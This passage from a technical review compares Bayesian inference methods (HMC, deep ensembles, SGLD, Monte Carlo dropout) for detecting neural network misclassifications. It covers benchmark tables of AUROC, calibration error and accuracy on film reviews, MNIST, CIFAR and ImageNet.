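| 1 | Anchored HMC | 88.8% | 0.943 ± 0.002 |

With the narrow prior, the difference between the two methods is well within the ensemble's standard error. With the wide prior, the ensemble is clearly better at detection, although HMC classifies more reviews correctly. Widening the prior improved the ensemble's AUROC by 0.063 and HMC's by 0.038, so the prior had a larger effect than the choice of inference method. HMC's improvement may not be due to the prior alone, because the anchor was also looser with the wide prior, at $s=0.35$ instead of 0.1.

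With the narrow prior, the ensemble members disagreed about half as much on the unrelated texts as on correctly classified reviews. Ranking by disagreement alone would therefore have put most of the unrelated texts among the safest inputs. A trained detector can learn to reverse this signal or to rely on the other five quantities, which may be why the ensemble still reached an AUROC of 0.896. The AUROC of a trained detector measures how much information the six quantities contain. A developer without labelled failures has to choose one score in advance and could get a much worse result.

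The relative rise in uncertainty on ordinary mistakes looks almost identical for HMC and the ensemble. With the wide prior, mutual information was about five times as high for HMC as for the ensemble, but for both methods it was 2.2 times as high on wrong predictions as on right ones. Total entropy was 2.0 times as high on wrong predictions for both.

A third test used CIFAR-10 photographs and a frozen image network, with 20,490 weights in the Bayesian layer. Here Liang and colleagues also varied the strength of the anchor. Raising $s$ loosens the anchor and brings the prior closer to its original width, but the prior stays centred on the trained solution. The table shows average total entropy for right and wrong predictions. Each HMC run used ten chains.

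| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Entropy, right | Entropy, wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 90.4% | 0.025 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 4.9 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 90.8% | 0.018 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 4.7 |
| Anchored HMC, $s=0.05$ | 90.7% | 0.007 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Anchored HMC, $s=0.1$ | 90.6% | 0.011 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 3.8 |
| Anchored HMC, $s=0.2$ | 90.2% | 0.025 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 3.4 |

A small amount of spread around the trained solution gave the best calibration. As the anchor loosened further, calibration worsened, and entropy rose proportionally more on correct predictions than on wrong ones. These results do not support the idea that a wider distribution separates errors better, although a lower ratio of entropy on wrong predictions to entropy on correct ones does not necessarily mean a lower AUROC.

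The trend may come from poor sampling. Each chain started at a random draw from the anchored prior and took only 200 steps. With a looser anchor, chains started further from the trained solution, so some of the extra entropy may be left over from the starting points. Running chains of several lengths at each value of $s$ would separate the effect of the distribution from that of stopping early.

### Misclassification scored on its own

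*URSABench*, a benchmark published in 2022 by Vadera, Li and colleagues, tests misclassification detection separately from the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Its smallest test, which includes HMC, uses all ten MNIST digits and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units. The researchers tuned each method's settings with up to 200 trials and averaged 100 networks per method.

The table's subspace sampler first finds the 20 directions in weight space along which ordinary training moves the network most, then samples only within them. The sampling algorithm is exact, but it samples from a posterior at a temperature of 5,000. This distribution is very different from the ordinary posterior because the 60,000 training images have only as much influence as 12 normally would.

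| Method | Accuracy | Misclassification AUROC ± standard deviation | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-batch HMC | 98.62% | 0.9807 ± 0.0003 | 768 |
| SGLD, cyclical steps | 98.57% | 0.9795 ± 0.0007 | 1,063 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 98.58% | 0.9769 ± 0.0019 | 377 |
| Small-batch HMC, cyclical steps | 98.36% | 0.9759 ± 0.0015 | 1,111 |
| HMC | 98.19% | 0.9734 ± 0.0012 | 178 |
| Subspace sampler | 98.40% | 0.9695 ± 0.0012 | 1,146 |
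| SGLD | 98.39% | 0.9679 ± 0.0233 | 765 |

HMC ranked fifth of seven methods at detecting errors and had the lowest accuracy. Its small-batch version detected errors best and had the highest accuracy. On unfamiliar images, however, HMC had the highest average AUROC.

The standard deviations measure variation across five runs on the same test images. The difference of 0.0073 between HMC and its small-batch version is large compared with that variation. But with only about 180 mistakes among 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.008. Part of this error cancels because both methods were tested on the same images, but a new test set could still change the ranking of methods this close.

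HMC's disadvantage comes partly from accuracy and partly from ranking. To separate the two, we can use the formula for the area under the generalised risk curve (AUGRC), where lower is better. It gives about 0.00064 for HMC and 0.00036 for the small-batch version. If HMC kept its AUROC but had the small-batch version's accuracy, its score would fall to about 0.00046. On this calculation, accuracy accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap and ranking for the rest. Changing the AUROC first makes the shares nearly equal, because the formula multiplies accuracy and AUROC together.

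These shares are approximate because the AUROC in the table is an average over several uncertainty scores. One of them is mutual information, so the average can't be used to test the theoretical guarantee directly, which covers only the total error score.

HMC's result is not strong evidence about the exact posterior either. The run took under three minutes on one graphics card, less than any other method in the table. Vadera and colleagues attribute the speed to the small problem, since the network and the full dataset fit in the card's memory. But in the short test with Liang and colleagues' network, an unfinished HMC run performed badly. HMC's low accuracy here may also be due to an unfinished run, or to the weights attached to dead pixels, which the data do not determine. A longer run with the same prior could distinguish these explanations.

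The benchmark's tests on larger networks leave out HMC, and none of its tests includes deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with two large architectures, SGLD with cyclical steps had a composite AUROC of 0.919 when it averaged 50 networks and 0.911 when it averaged nine. Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.914 and took about a ninth as long to train as the 50-network version. Changing the number of samples, which also changes the length of the run, can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods.

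On ImageNet, all nine methods had composite scores between 0.845 and 0.851. Small-batch HMC has a score of 0.850 in one table but 0.862 in another, which compares methods for use on small devices, with the same six samples and the same accuracy. This discrepancy is twice the difference between the best and worst methods, so the ImageNet results do not justify ranking them.

The second table also includes conventional networks. Their scores are close to those of small-batch HMC:

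| Data and network | Small-batch HMC | Single network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.929 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.943 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.884 | 0.874 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.862 | 0.861 |

The comparison is slightly biased against the sampler. Vadera and colleagues include disagreement in the average for small-batch HMC but not in the average for the single network. If disagreement detects mistakes less well than total entropy, including it lowers the sampler's average. The device's memory also held only 12 of the 50 sampled WideResNets. A fairer test would use total entropy for both methods and include all 50 sampled networks.

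### Calibration and unequal costs

The 2021 HMC reference from Izmailov and colleagues is closer to convergence than the short runs in these detection studies. They reported its calibration but not how well its confidence separates mistakes from correct predictions. HMC had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on both CIFAR datasets, but it was only about as well calibrated as SGLD, mean-field inference and the deep ensemble. Mean-field inference was especially well calibrated on CIFAR-100, and a single network had the highest calibration error on both datasets.

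In one preliminary experiment, Izmailov and colleagues kept the network, data and prior fixed and lengthened HMC's trajectories, so that successive samples depended less on one another. Accuracy and log-likelihood improved, but calibration error changed less and was generally low at every length. Measuring misclassification AUROC at each length would have directly tested whether better sampling improves failure detection.

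The shape of the prior had a small effect on calibration on film reviews. With 80 samples, the calibration error was 0.029 for the Gaussian prior, 0.025 for a mixture of Gaussians and 0.024 for the logistic prior. These differences are hard to interpret because each figure comes from a single chain.

Calibration matters in its own right when some mistakes are worse than others. Vadera and colleagues included a test in which the system chooses the label with the lowest expected loss. For CIFAR-10, failing to recognise a vehicle has a loss of 1.0 and any other mistake has a loss of 0.1. If a network gives a picture a probability of 0.2 of being a ship and 0.8 of being a cat, the expected loss is $0.2\times1.0=0.20$ for answering "cat" and $0.8\times0.1=0.08$ for answering "ship", so the system should answer "ship". If the probability of a ship were 0.05, it should answer "cat".

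Two methods that rank inputs the same way can thus make different decisions if their probabilities differ. In the benchmark, methods with better log-likelihood and accuracy tended to make decisions with lower loss. HMC's better log-likelihood on CIFAR therefore has some practical value, even if it ranks errors no better than an ensemble does.

Izmailov and colleagues also explain how averaging overconfident networks can give well-calibrated predictions. They suggest that a wide prior favours networks that are almost certain about every image. This would fit the jumps between probabilities near 0 and near 1 within their HMC chains. If 70% of the samples give one of two classes a probability of 0.99 and the other 30% give it 0.01, the average is about 0.70.

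In this example, total entropy is 0.61 and mutual information is 0.56, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between samples. When the samples are this confident on every input, the two scores rank inputs almost identically, so using mutual information does little harm. But when the members of an ensemble agree on a moderate probability, mutual information can leave out most of the uncertainty. In Liang and colleagues' digit experiment, disagreement made up 42% of the average entropy on wrong predictions for long HMC but only 7% for the ensemble. Detecting errors by mutual information alone could therefore favour HMC even if the averaged probabilities of both methods ranked errors equally well.
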